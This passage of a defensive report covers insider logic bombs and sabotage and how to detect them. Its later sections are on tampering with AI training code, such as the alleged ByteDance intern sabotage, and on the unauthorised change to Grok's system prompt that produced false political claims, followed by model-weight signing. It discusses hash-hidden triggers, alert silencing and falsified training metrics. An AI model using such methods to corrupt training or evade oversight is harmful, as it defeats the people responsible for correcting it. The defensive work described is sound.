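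| Closing access first | An abrupt and hurtful dismissal, a poor handover, and new passwords for colleagues | Nothing, and it may set the code off |
| Watching afterwards | Someone on call, perhaps for months | Shortens the damage but can't prevent it |

Closing access before telling employees they have lost their jobs mainly hurts people who would never have harmed anyone. The practice is common in the United States, according to Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026), and some workers learn that they have lost their jobs when they can't log in. Ars Technica considers this neither generous nor humane, though it accepts the security reason. An employer can reduce the hurt by closing the account while the person is walking to the meeting, doing the same for every departing administrator regardless of why they are leaving, and offering to retrieve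 personal files. Staff without privileged access can do much less damage, so there is less reason to treat them this way.

An administrator who resigns chooses when to give notice, but the employer can still remove his root access that day. He can spend his remaining weeks explaining the systems to a colleague who enters the commands. This would not have stopped Duronio, whose code was already on the servers when he resigned.

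Some dismissals are too sudden for the first three steps, for example when a manager discovers a theft that morning. The employer can then shut the person out without disabling his account. It takes his laptop, ends his sessions, changes his password and blocks his remote access, but leaves the account enabled until the review is complete. Lu's code checked whether his account was enabled, so these steps would not have triggered it. A bomb that checked something else, such as his last login, could still go off, so the review can't wait long. After the review, the employer should disable the account rather than delete it. If systems then fail, an engineer can re-enable the account, with a password the former employee doesn't know, and see whether they recover.

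### How far back to look, and how long to watch

Gardner and colleagues advise reviewing at least 30 days of a person's activity before and after the departure, and 90 days if the records exist. Thirty days may be enough for their examples, which concern company data sent to outside email or storage accounts, but it is too short for logic bombs. Lu had introduced his code at least 36 days before Eaton put him on leave. The three test versions of Lloyd's bomb were 41, 80 and 140 days old when Omega dismissed him. A 30-day review would have missed all four, and a 90-day review would have missed only the oldest of Lloyd's tests.

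The guide gives more details of what is apparently the case of the 50,000 debtor accounts. The programmer planted his bomb soon after his employer put him on a performance plan, and lost his job later, when he stopped coming to work. Backup tapes restored the records and showed that he had written the code. In such a case, the review should go back to the start of the dispute, because the person had a motive from then on. If the company has approved versions of its scripts, it can compare all its current scripts with them instead of guessing a date.

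Lu's code ran on the day he lost access, Duronio's ten days after he resigned, and Lloyd's 21 days after his dismissal. Makwana planned to wait 99 days, and the programmer who inserted the stray letter "i" had been gone for five months. Monitoring systems closely for three or four months after someone leaves would therefore cover most of these cases. The monitoring also has to withstand sabotage, since Makwana's code would have silenced the alerts before doing anything else. Every server could send a regular signal to a computer that the administrators can't change, which would raise the alarm if the signals stopped.

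The administrator who set his logic bomb to go off on his birthday never lost his job, so a procedure triggered by an employee's departure would never have started.

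## Searching live systems for dormant code

That administrator was Yung-Hsun Lin, who worked for Medco Health Solutions, a New Jersey company that managed prescription drug benefits. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Yung-Hsun Lin*, he planted the code on Medco's servers on 3 October 2003, three days before the company laid off four other administrators, and edited its trigger in November. The code failed on his birthday, 23 April 2004, so he corrected it in September and set it to run on the same date in 2005. A colleague investigating a system error found it on 1 January 2005, fifteen months after Lin planted it and 112 days before it was due to run.

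One of the databases the logic bomb would have wiped listed the drug conflicts that pharmacists checked before dispensing a patient's medicine. Lin pleaded guilty, and in January 2008 a judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison and ordered him to pay $81,200 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Systems Administrator Gets 30 Months in Prison for Planting "Logic Bomb"* (2008).

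Computerwoche's *Man indicted for planting logic bomb in IT systems* calls the error the colleague was investigating "unrelated", but it is unclear from the indictment whether Lin's changes had caused it. Either way, nobody was looking for a bomb. The failed run in April 2004 may have left an error message in a log, and an administrator who investigated it could have found the code eight months earlier.

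### How people have found logic bombs

Most sabotage comes to light because something breaks or looks wrong. In the 49-case study, Keeney and colleagues found that an irregularity revealed 63% of the attacks and a system failure revealed 42%, with both playing a part in 10%. People outside the security staff noticed 71% of the attacks, and customers were among those who noticed 24%. Security staff and system administrators noticed 22%. These figures cover sabotage of every kind and mostly describe discovery after the damage had begun, whereas a bomb that has not gone off produces no damage for customers to notice.

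| Case | How the code came to light | Time in place | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medco | A colleague investigated a system error | 15 months | None |
| Fannie Mae | An engineer scrolled to the bottom of a script | 5 days | None |
| Contractor who lost the work to another firm | Three servers failed, and an administrator found the code before it ran on two more | Not published | Three servers offline |
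| Eaton | The company investigated a crash of its production servers | Not published | A crash, with a worse lockout to come |
| Siemens | Staff got the password during an urgent order | About two years | Repeated failures |
| UBS | Servers deleted their files | Up to four months | Over 1,000 machines |

Cappelli and colleagues describe the third case. The contractor had proposed that the organisation replace one of his fellow administrators. The organisation refused and gave the work to another firm, and he then planted the bombs.

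A planned search did not find the bomb first in any of the six cases. Public cases may make such searches seem less successful than they are, since a company that finds a bomb during a routine check can remove it and dismiss the author without going to court. But a company that relies on chance may have to wait as long as Medco did, and a search takes less work if each step reduces the code the next one has to cover.

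### List everything that can start by itself

Dormant code needs something to start it, so the search begins with a list of every place from which code can run without anyone asking for it:

- startup scripts, like the one Duronio altered at UBS
- scheduled jobs
- routine scripts that already run for another purpose, such as the morning check at Fannie Mae
- login scripts, which run when a particular person or any user logs in
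- database triggers, which are instructions stored in a database that run when someone adds, changes or deletes a record
- macros, the small programs inside documents and spreadsheets

Such a list catches code that its author put in the right place but did not disguise. How often somebody needs to make the list depends on the machine, as the case of Daniel Rhyne shows. Rhyne, the engineer mentioned at the beginning who demanded 20 bitcoin from his employer, worked for Messer North America, a supplier of industrial and medical gases (Topping, 2026, *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage*).

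The criminal complaint *United States of America v. Daniel Rhyne* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024) describes how Rhyne prepared. On 9 November 2023 he created an unauthorised virtual machine, software that behaves like a separate computer, on the company's network. Over the next two weeks he used it to reach an administrator account on the domain controller, the server that checks logins on a Windows network. On the morning of 25 November he created about sixteen scheduled tasks on the domain controller.

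Six of the tasks were due that day, starting at 4 pm. They were meant to delete 13 administrator accounts and change the passwords of 301 users and of local administrator accounts on 254 servers and 3,284 workstations. The rest were meant to shut down dozens of servers over several days, starting on 3 December. These are the planned numbers, and Topping points out that the complaint does not establish that every listed computer locked its users out.

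Rhyne began creating the tasks at 8:12 am, less than eight hours before the first was due. A weekly or even nightly list of scheduled tasks would almost certainly have come too late to stop the first ones. An automatic alert for every new task on the domain controller would have given the company most of a working day to respond. Someone who listed the remaining tasks that evening, after the first six had run, would still have had a week to cancel the shutdowns.

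The virtual machine had been running for sixteen days, so comparing the machines on the network with an approved inventory would have given a much earlier warning. But the inventory would have had to come from someone else, because Rhyne was the company's specialist in virtual machines.

Investigators connected the hidden virtual machine to Rhyne partly through web browsing. Whenever someone browsed on the virtual machine, browsing on Rhyne's laptop stopped, which suggests that one person was using both. The virtual machine, the altered user accounts and the email account used to send the ransom demand also shared a password. Rhyne pleaded guilty on 1 April 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty* (2026). A judge sentenced him on 28 September, and prosecutors announced the sentence in October.

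A list can also be incomplete because the saboteur controls the machine that produces it. Kaspersky describes scheduled tasks that attackers have hidden from the standard Windows listing tools. A searcher can reduce this risk by copying the disk and reading the copy on a computer the suspect has never administered. Even a complete list, which may have thousands of entries at a large company, doesn't show which ones are harmful.

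### Compare the files with a trusted baseline

A baseline is a record of what a machine should contain, made when its owner had good reason to trust the machine. It usually consists of a fingerprint of every file. A program later recalculates the fingerprints and reports any file that is new, missing or different. Keeney and colleagues consider this one of the most effective ways to detect malicious code from insiders. They recommend storing the baseline securely and requiring more than one person to authorise any update to it.

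This comparison catches changes no matter how well they are hidden within a file. At Medco, Lin changed the scripts at least three times, and a comparison after any of those changes would have shown it.

Comparing a system with a baseline fails if the bomb is older than the baseline. If Medco had made its first baseline in January 2004, Lin's code would have counted as normal until he repaired it that September. A safer baseline comes from outside the machine, such as the software maker's original files, the approved source code or a backup that predates the dispute.

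The searcher has to compare a database's stored instructions with the baseline separately from its data, as with the Siemens spreadsheets, whose code could be read only with a password. A program can keep running in memory after someone deletes its file, so the searcher should also compare running programs with the baseline.

### Explain every difference

Most differences will be innocent, because administrators install updates and fix faults every week. As Keeney and colleagues note, software can flag a change, but a person has to decide whether it is malicious.

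The reviewer matches each difference with an approved change and checks that the change did only what its author had permission to do. If nobody can produce an approval, someone who did not write the code reads it and finds out what it is for. The author's explanation isn't enough. Lin's job, for example, included maintaining the Medco servers, so he could have described any edit as maintenance.

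Grouping identical changes across servers leaves the reviewer with fewer to explain. If 70 servers each have 30 changed files, there are 2,100 differences. But if 25 of the changes on each server come from updates that went to all of them, the reviewer has those 25 shared changes and 350 others to explain. Changes that appear on only one machine are a good place to start, since Makwana's lines were in a script on a single production server. The shared changes still need an explanation, because Duronio put his code on more than a thousand machines.

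This step catches unauthorised changes, including those that look harmless. It fails when the reviewer is tired or when the bomb was part of a properly approved change.

### Run a copy in the future

Dormant code that the comparison missed may still run when its trigger condition is met. A searcher can look for it by copying the system, moving the copy's clock forward and watching what happens. Greg Olson used this method on the Omega server after the damage, but a company can use it before any damage occurs.

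The copy must be disconnected from the real network, because a careless test of code like Makwana's could start its spread early. The copy must also include every machine the code depends on, which in his case meant the development server.

Changing the date on the copy doesn't always trigger a bomb. The UBS timer slept for up to ten days between checks, and on many systems a sleeping program waits the full time even if someone changes the clock. Restarting the copy after each date change avoids this, because the bomb's persistence mechanism relaunches the timer program.

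The time of day matters too. The UBS code triggered only in the second half of the hour, so even on the right Monday, a five-minute test at 10:00 would have missed it, while one at 10:45 would have caught it.

If each restart and test takes five minutes, testing each day of the coming year once takes about 30 hours. Testing every hour of every day takes 730 hours, or roughly a day with thirty copies running in parallel. The searcher should also disable each administrator's account in turn, to look for a trigger like Lu's. With twenty administrators, that adds only twenty tests if the date stays the same. Testing every account on every day of the year takes 7,300 tests, or about 608 hours. These tests could still miss a bomb that also depends on a third condition nobody has thought of.

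Legitimate software also fails in these tests, because licences and security certificates expire. Running a clean copy through the same dates helps to separate these failures from suspicious ones. Any failure that remains is worth investigating, even a minor one. Lin's first version contained an error, so a test would have deleted nothing, and the only sign might have been a script that stopped unexpectedly on 23 April.

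### Tools that look for unusual conditions

Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can help with the code that is left. In *TriggerScope*, Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues (2016) applied it to logic bombs in Android apps. They reasoned that a bomb's payload may look ordinary, such as a navigation app contacting a server, but the condition that triggers it has to be narrow. Their tool, which shares the paper's name, works in four stages.

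1. It traces the values that the program could hold at each point, and notes which ones come from the clock, the phone's location or an incoming text message.
2. For each block of code, it works out which conditions must be true before that block runs, and removes those that make no difference.
3. It marks a condition as suspicious if it compares one of these values with a fixed one, such as a particular date.
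4. It checks whether the condition controls a sensitive operation, either directly or by changing a value that a later condition uses.

Fratantonio and colleagues tested TriggerScope on 9,313 supposedly harmless apps. It flagged 35, a false-alarm rate of 0.38%. With the first two stages alone, the rate would have been almost 15%. One of the flagged apps displayed a welcome message at a railway station in Japan. Another unlocked the phone when it received a text message containing a long fixed string. The researchers confirmed this backdoor on a real phone, so at least one of the 35 flags was correct.

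The tool also caught all fourteen malicious apps. Fourteen is too few to establish a detection rate, because a tool that misses one bomb in ten would still have a 23% chance of catching them all. A contractor had built eleven of the apps for a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, so they may not resemble what a disgruntled administrator would write.

Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, could not obtain TriggerScope, so they built their own version from the published description and ran it on 508,122 apps. It finished analysing 80% of them and flagged 99,651. They checked the flagged apps against VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus scanners. Even if every flagged app that at least one scanner also detected was malicious, false alarms would still make up 17% of the apps analysed.

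They then tried to lower the rate to the original figure. The main obstacle was the tool's list of 12,755 sensitive operations, which includes common ones such as writing to a log.

| Version | False alarms | Malicious apps missed |
|---|---|---|
| TriggerScope, original test | 0.38% | None of 14 |
| Samhi and Bartel's version, full list of sensitive operations | 17% or more | 46% |
| The same, with over 90% of the list removed | About 0.4% | 70–95% |
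| The same, ignoring code outside the app's main package | 0.3% | Not reported |

The last version could skip more than 93% of an app's code, and a malware writer could evade it by putting the logic bomb in a package with a different name.

Samhi and Bartel's version of TriggerScope may have differed from the original in some detail that the published description left out, but they sent their paper to TriggerScope's developers, who saw no significant problem with it. The larger test is the better guide to what another organisation should expect, because it used far more apps and tried many settings. It covered only phone apps, though, and company scripts may produce even more false alarms because payroll and month-end jobs legitimately depend on dates.

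A high false-alarm rate is less of a problem for someone searching a single company's code. If a tool flags 17% of 2,000 scripts, an engineer has 340 to read, which takes about 57 hours at ten minutes each. The tool can also speed up the reading. When Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand, its output helped them find the malicious code in less than two minutes on average.

TriggerScope's analysis time rose steeply with the number of objects and branches in a program, so a saboteur who knows about the tool could add useless ones to make the analysis run out of time. A searcher should therefore treat an unfinished analysis as a reason to read the script. The tool also covers only three kinds of condition, and it would need to be extended to recognise a check for a disabled account.

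Later tools look for conditions that are unusual compared with those in other apps. Difuzer's developers reported that 99% of its findings were the suspicious hidden operations it was designed to find, but only about 30% of those were logic bombs. *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context Aware Anomaly Detection* uses logic bombs mainly to locate the malicious part of an app. A short list of code locations to inspect is more useful to an investigator than a verdict on the whole program.

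AI models can also read the remaining scripts, without being told in advance which kinds of condition to look for. Their answers call for caution, because in the 2026 test by Chen and colleagues the commercial reviewer often blocked a faulty change without correctly explaining why. That test covered new changes and ordinary vulnerabilities, so a search for planted code could go better or worse. A company can measure this on its own systems by having one trusted person hide ten harmless bombs that only write a line to a log, keep a list of them, and count how many the search finds.

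### What no tool can decide

Better tools will reduce the errors, but no program can give the right answer for all code. To prove this, suppose somebody has written a checker that correctly determines whether any given program will ever delete the customer database.

1. Take any program that performs a calculation and touches no files.
2. Add an instruction at the end that deletes the customer database.
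3. The new program deletes the database only if the calculation finishes, so the checker's answer reveals whether it ever does.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every calculation. The checker therefore cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends the result to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a delete command.

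The theorem rules out a tool that gives a correct yes-or-no answer for every program, but it allows one that sometimes returns "don't know". Most maintenance scripts are short and simple enough to analyse, so a company can refuse to run any that its reviewers and tools can't. Honest programmers will sometimes have to rewrite a script more plainly as a result.

A tool that finds the condition may still be unable to determine what would satisfy it. A programmer can store only a hash of the trigger, a fingerprint of the kind used to compare files. The code then hashes each incoming message, for example, and runs the payload if the result matches. There is no practical way to work backwards from a good hash to the original message. If the app that unlocked phones had stored its string this way, Fratantonio and colleagues would have seen the comparison without knowing which message to send.

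An investigator can still try to guess the trigger, but success depends on how many values it could take. The next ten years contain about 3,650 dates, and a computer can hash all of them in well under a second. A list of 10,000 staff usernames takes hardly any longer. A trigger of twenty random lower-case letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take more than 600 billion years.

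The system's owner can remove the danger without knowing the phrase. Legitimate programs use hashes to check passwords and verify downloads, so a comparison with a stored hash isn't proof of sabotage. If nobody can explain why a maintenance script contains such a comparison, an engineer can save a copy as evidence, remove the comparison, and check whether the script still works.

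## Protecting AI training code from tampering

A maintenance script has a known job, so an engineer can usually tell whether a line belongs there. Training code is harder to judge, because researchers write much of it to find out whether an idea works. If the model performs badly, the obvious explanation is that the idea was poor.

### From the data to the released model

Companies train large models on clusters of linked computers with GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Different people can interfere at each stage between the raw data and the released model.

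| Stage | Who can usually make a change | Trace it should leave | Why the trace may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data engineers, and anyone who can write to the shared storage | New file fingerprints, and entries in the storage log | Nobody took fingerprints of the original data |
| Code and settings | Researchers and engineers on the project | An entry in the version-control system | Someone edited the copy on the cluster instead |
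| Cluster jobs | Whoever starts the job, and the cluster's administrators | A record of who ran which code on which machines | Someone logged in to a machine directly |
| Checkpoints | The job, and anyone who can write to its output folder | A new fingerprint and date | Someone reset the date, and the system took no fingerprint when the job saved the file |
| Evaluation | Whoever writes the tests or supplies the model for testing | Scores that another team can't reproduce | Nobody repeats the tests |
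| Release | Engineers who run the public service | An entry in the release tool | Someone with enough access bypassed the tool |

Training code includes software that nobody on the project wrote. Many training programs rely on PyTorch, a free library of machine-learning functions, and several projects may share one installed copy. Anyone who can edit that copy can affect all of those projects without changing their own code.

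Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models began with the deletion of data. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, describes how a company moved one department's data to a new cluster and told staff they no longer had permission to use the old one. An engineer surnamed Wang replied "received", as did all his colleagues, but his login still worked. At about four in the afternoon on 3 September 2024, he logged in to the old cluster and couldn't find his department's folder. He then ordered the deletion of everything in another department's folder and went home.

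The deletion ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to Wang's computer. It affected about 89 terabytes, including several of the company's own models and their training data. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan in compensation. An appeal court upheld the judgment on 26 June 2026.

Wang's command took effect immediately, so it was not a logic bomb. The company had announced a restriction without removing the access, as with the ban at Fannie Mae. An alert would also have helped. If the deletion ran at a steady five terabytes an hour, an alert set at one terabyte would have gone off after about twelve minutes.

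### Why a sabotaged run looks like bad luck

Stopping a training run halfway is harder to notice than deleting files, because runs routinely stop halfway. Meta's Llama 3 paper reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours, according to 虎嗅's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 1,000 would have three or four interruptions a week. That number would vary by about two by chance, so one extra stoppage caused by a saboteur would not stand out.

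Runs that finish also vary. Training begins from random numbers and takes the data in random order, both of which depend on a starting value called the random seed. Two honest runs with different seeds will end with somewhat different scores. Suppose the scores of honest runs have a standard deviation of one point, and tampering lowers the average by one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual 5% significance test, a researcher needs about this many runs of each kind:

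2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 16

Sixteen clean runs and sixteen suspect ones are feasible if each takes an hour on one machine, but not if each takes a month on a thousand GPUs.

Rare faults pose a different problem because they are hard to reproduce on a smaller scale, whether the cause is a loose cable, an accidental bug or sabotage by a colleague. If a fault occurs on each GPU about once in a million training steps, a thousand GPUs each doing a thousand steps an hour will hit it about once an hour. A researcher who runs the same program on eight GPUs for an hour has less than a 1% chance of seeing it.

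### ByteDance, 2024

Tian Keyu joined the commercial technology team of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as an undergraduate intern in 2021 and stayed on after starting graduate study at Peking University. The company dismissed him in August 2024, and the story became public two months later on Chinese social media. Posts alleged that an intern had put malicious code into a training cluster and caused up to $10 million in damage. They also said he sat in meetings about the problem and pretended to know nothing.

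ByteDance confirmed that an intern had interfered with model training, according to Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*. The company called the rumoured losses, and the claim that 8,000 GPUs were involved, "seriously exaggerated", and said that its online business, commercial projects and large models were unaffected.

Xu (2024) reports in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training* that, according to an internal notice of 5 November, the tampering took place in June and July and was motivated by anger over the allocation of resources. According to TechNode, the company went to court because Tian repeatedly denied any involvement. It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Reuters reporters Mo and Goh called such a large claim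 against an intern unusual.

The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected its 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Tian also had to forfeit all his wages, according to Bloomberg, which saw the ruling and is cited in 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' wages plus the company's legal costs, so the two penalties may overlap. ByteDance has appealed, and as of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a ruling on the appeal.

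The award establishes that Tian broke his contract, but not how he interfered or for how long. On 12 October 2026 he gave his account in a podcast. Less than thirteen hours later, former colleagues published a long statement contradicting it.

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About five times in roughly ten days | March to July 2024 |
| What he interfered with | A research project in his team | One other intern's programs | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
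| How | By writing and altering code | By stopping or freezing programs by hand, with a script that GPT helped him write | By altering software that the cluster's users shared |

Tian says that the other intern had been stopping colleagues' programs and that managers did nothing about it. He admits he acted wrongly but denies wanting more computing power for himself.

The former colleagues describe something much closer to the sabotage in the earlier cases. According to 虎嗅's summary of their statement, one version of LlamaGen, an image-generation project with fewer than 100 GPUs, trained badly in March for no clear reason. It depended on a component that Tian had supplied. The problem went away when the author downloaded a fresh copy of the component, and nobody suspected sabotage at the time. The colleagues now say Tian had mixed random noise into the component's weights.

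They say he turned to Goku, a video project, in April. Faults appeared at random while the logged figures looked normal, and the altered files still showed their old dates. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle watched the runs around the clock in shifts. According to the statement, Tian joined the meetings about the faults and changed his code to suit where they were searching. Some colleagues began to doubt their technical judgement.

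The failure rate might have revealed the tampering. The colleagues say that Goku's runs at first broke down once every day or two, and later failed within two or three hours. Goku started with about as many GPUs as Tian's own project, which had more than a thousand. At the Llama 3 rate, a run on one to two thousand GPUs would be interrupted every one to two days, which matches the early figure. The later failure rate is roughly ten to twenty times higher. The comparison is rough because the hardware differed, and an accidental bug could cause the same increase, but the increase was a good reason to compare the software on the machines with a clean copy.

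The team discovered the tampering by chance, as at Medco and Fannie Mae. On 30 July, a team member investigating a fault noticed altered data-loading code on one machine. According to the login records, only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. Tian said he had wanted to study the code, but the next day a colleague found a set of suspicious scripts in his personal folder.

The colleagues signed the statement, and 凤凰网 confirmed that two of them were joint first authors of the Goku project. But they are also the injured party, and they wrote partly to warn investors in the company Tian has since founded. Tian's version, which covers ten days, conflicts even with ByteDance's more cautious one, which covers June and July. ByteDance's dates don't confirm the colleagues' account of March to May either. The safest conclusion is that Tian interfered with other people's training jobs over several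 weeks. The more elaborate methods attributed to him are credible but unproven.

If the colleagues are right, the faults are a borderline case of a logic bomb, because chance triggered them instead of a date or an event. By Tian's account, nothing was dormant. Either way, interns had too much power on the cluster. Even in Tian's version, two of them could stop other people's programs. Allowing only a job's owner or a cluster operator to stop it would have prevented this.

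Tian's project was to train an image model, and he set up a trial version that the team tested every day. In the statement, his colleagues also allege that this version was really PixArt, an open-source model, packaged so that the engineers who installed it could not read the code. It allegedly added the word "City" to every request, so that nobody who typed the same request into PixArt would get a matching picture. Testers had wondered why so many pictures had buildings in the background. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网 published its report. A team can rule out such a swap by having testers load the checkpoint directly from the training job's output folder.

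### Grok's system prompt, 2025

The case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, happened at the release stage. Its chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X, follows a system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before each conversation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation. Grok then made false claims about crimes against white South Africans when answering questions on all sorts of subjects.

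VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement that a change to Grok's prompt directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that someone had "circumvented" its existing review process for prompt changes. The company reversed the change, began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub and promised further checks on what its employees can modify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

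The instruction took effect immediately and users saw the results within hours, so this was not a logic bomb. There is also no evidence of a grudge. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that the company disclosed neither who made the change nor how. Grok described the instruction to users, but language models often make things up, so an investigator needs the saved text of it. Everything known about the cause comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming one person.

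The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. If both explanations are true, xAI had three months to make its review rule impossible to bypass and failed to do so. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders examine them, but only if the published text is the one in use. A program could compare the live prompt with the approved one every minute and wake someone if they differ, which matters when a change is made at 3:15 in the morning.

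A prompt is also the easiest thing to repair, because restoring the old text removes the instruction. Tampering during training can leave its effect in the weights even after someone fixes the code. The company may then have to return to a checkpoint from before the change and repeat all the training since.

### Which software controls carry over

**Two-person approval** works for code that many people depend on and for the settings of an expensive final run, but it doesn't suit every experiment. A researcher may start dozens of small jobs in a day, and if each had to wait for a colleague, people would soon find ways around the rule. A laboratory can let small experiments run without approval in an area where they can read the shared data and software but not change them, and require a second person's approval for anything that other people's work relies on.

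This division would have helped at ByteDance whichever account is true, mainly because it limits write access. If the colleagues are right, the altered files were copies installed on the cluster, which no reviewer of the project's own code would have opened.

**Pinned dependencies** are a fixed list of the outside libraries a program uses, with the exact version and often the fingerprint of each. The installation tool rejects anything that doesn't match. The list protects against a bad download, but not against someone who edits the library after installation. Each job should therefore start from a fresh, read-only copy of the approved software, which the cluster should discard when the job ends. This also helps diagnose accidental faults, because a failure that recurs after a fresh start on different machines probably comes from the data or the approved code.

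**Logs that the code's author cannot change or delete** should record who started each job, with which version of the code, which settings and data, and on which machines. These entries and the fingerprints of the resulting files form a provenance record once the system signs them. The logs should also record direct logins to the machines, because such records narrowed the suspects at ByteDance to two people.

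The training code produces the metrics that researchers watch during training, so anyone who can alter that code can also make it report normal values. A separate program that the project's members can't edit should periodically load a checkpoint and measure its performance again.

**Re-running a suspicious job** is more useful in training than in most software, if the job is repeatable. An engineer takes a checkpoint from before the suspected problem and repeats a few hundred steps with the same data, settings and random seed, but on other machines with a fresh copy of the software. The results should nearly match. The last decimal places may differ because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, so the laboratory has to measure the normal difference beforehand. One such comparison can replace the 32 complete runs in the earlier example because it removes most of the random variation.

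The method fails if the tampering is in the approved code, because both runs will then contain it, just as two builds of the XZ package would both have had the backdoor. It can also miss a fault too rare to occur in a few hundred steps. In that case, comparing the files is quicker and does not depend on the fault occurring during the run.

An unexplained run of failures also calls for discretion, because the saboteur may be among the people investigating it. Siemens asked Tinley to diagnose his own sabotage, and Tian's colleagues say he attended the meetings about his. Two people from outside the project can compare the software and read the login records before anyone discusses the results with the whole team. If they find an ordinary bug, they will have delayed the project by a day without accusing anyone.

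### When AI models write the code

Controls that depend on people reading each change weaken first as AI agents write more code. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers who each use AI agents to make 50 changes a day. At five minutes per change, reading all 5,000 would take 417 hours, or the full working day of 52 people. In practice, the approvers would skim, and their approval would offer little protection.

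Coding agents also make authorship less clear. The version-control system may record that an agent made a change, but an investigator needs to know who told it to, so the log should store the instructions and the name of the person who gave them. Tian said that GPT helped write his script. Code written with such help shows fewer of its author's habits and takes less skill to write, so neither its style nor the ability to write it narrows the list of suspects much.

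Two-person approval can also turn into one-person approval without anyone breaking a rule. If a researcher directs one agent to write a change and another to review it, the change has a separate author and reviewer on record, but one person directs both. To prevent this, someone other than the researcher has to control the reviewing agent's instructions.

Write restrictions, fresh copies of the software, fingerprints and repeated runs scale much better, because programs can carry them out 5,000 times a day. That frees people to review the code in which a single change could spoil or falsify many results. This includes the code that loads the data, updates the weights, records the figures and runs the evaluations, and the rules that decide who may change any of these. If 2% of the changes in the example fall into this group, spending half an hour on each would take 50 hours a day, or the work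 of six or seven people.

AI reviewers can read the rest, but research code presents a difficulty beyond those that Chen and colleagues found in ordinary software. A lower learning rate or a smaller sample of data may be sabotage, a mistake or a sensible decision, and the code looks the same in all three cases. A reviewer can judge such a choice only against a written plan of the experiment, so researchers should record the important settings and the reasons for them before the run begins.

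A laboratory can measure how well its reviewers detect tampering by planting flaws in copies of finished experiments, just as a company can test its search for logic bombs by planting harmless ones. Half the copies should be left unaltered to measure how often reviewers raise false alarms. The test has to be fairly large to give a precise estimate. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 46% to 88%.

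## Checking that model weights have not been altered

Reviewing training code doesn't protect weights after a job has saved them. If Tian added noise to the weights of the component he supplied to LlamaGen, as his former colleagues allege, nobody could have found it by reading the project's code, but comparing his copy with a fresh download would have exposed it within minutes.

Such a comparison shows whether a file is the one that training originally produced. It can't detect tampering during training, because the altered weights are then the original and every later copy will match them. To find such tampering, a company has to check the training itself, usually by repeating some of it.

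### Hashes and signatures

A program can check whether model weights have changed by comparing the files' hashes, as it would for scripts. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. Changing one weight from 0.0213 to 0.0214 produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a file while keeping its hash the same.

A hash stored next to the weights is of little use if a saboteur can replace both. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of keys.

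1. When the training job saves the weights, a program calculates their hash.
2. The signer combines the hash with a private key, which is a secret number, to produce the signature.
3. The signer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them.
4. Before loading the weights, the recipient's program calculates the hash of its own copy and checks the signature against it. If a single weight has changed, the check fails.

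A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. A saboteur who holds the key can alter the weights and sign them again, so that the signature is still valid. A signature also can't reveal changes made before signing. Similarly, a valid signature on the XZ Utils release would have shown only that it came from Jia Tan.

The protected log of training jobs should therefore record each checkpoint's hash when the job saves the file. The private key should be kept in a signing service that no one person can operate alone. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against backdoors, also recommends regularly checking that the models in public use still match their reference hashes. Engineers often convert weights to a more compact number format before release, which changes the hash, so a second person should repeat the conversion and confirm that it produces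 the same file before anyone signs it.

### Who signs models

The main public standard comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of free software. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented it in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A large model usually consists of many files, so the signing tool first writes a manifest that lists each file's location and hash (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*). The signature covers the manifest, so swapping any one file makes the check fail.

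According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. OpenSSF says it has also integrated the standard into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, where a prototype signs models automatically when they are uploaded. A signature made at upload can't reveal a change made between training and upload, so developers should sign models when training ends.

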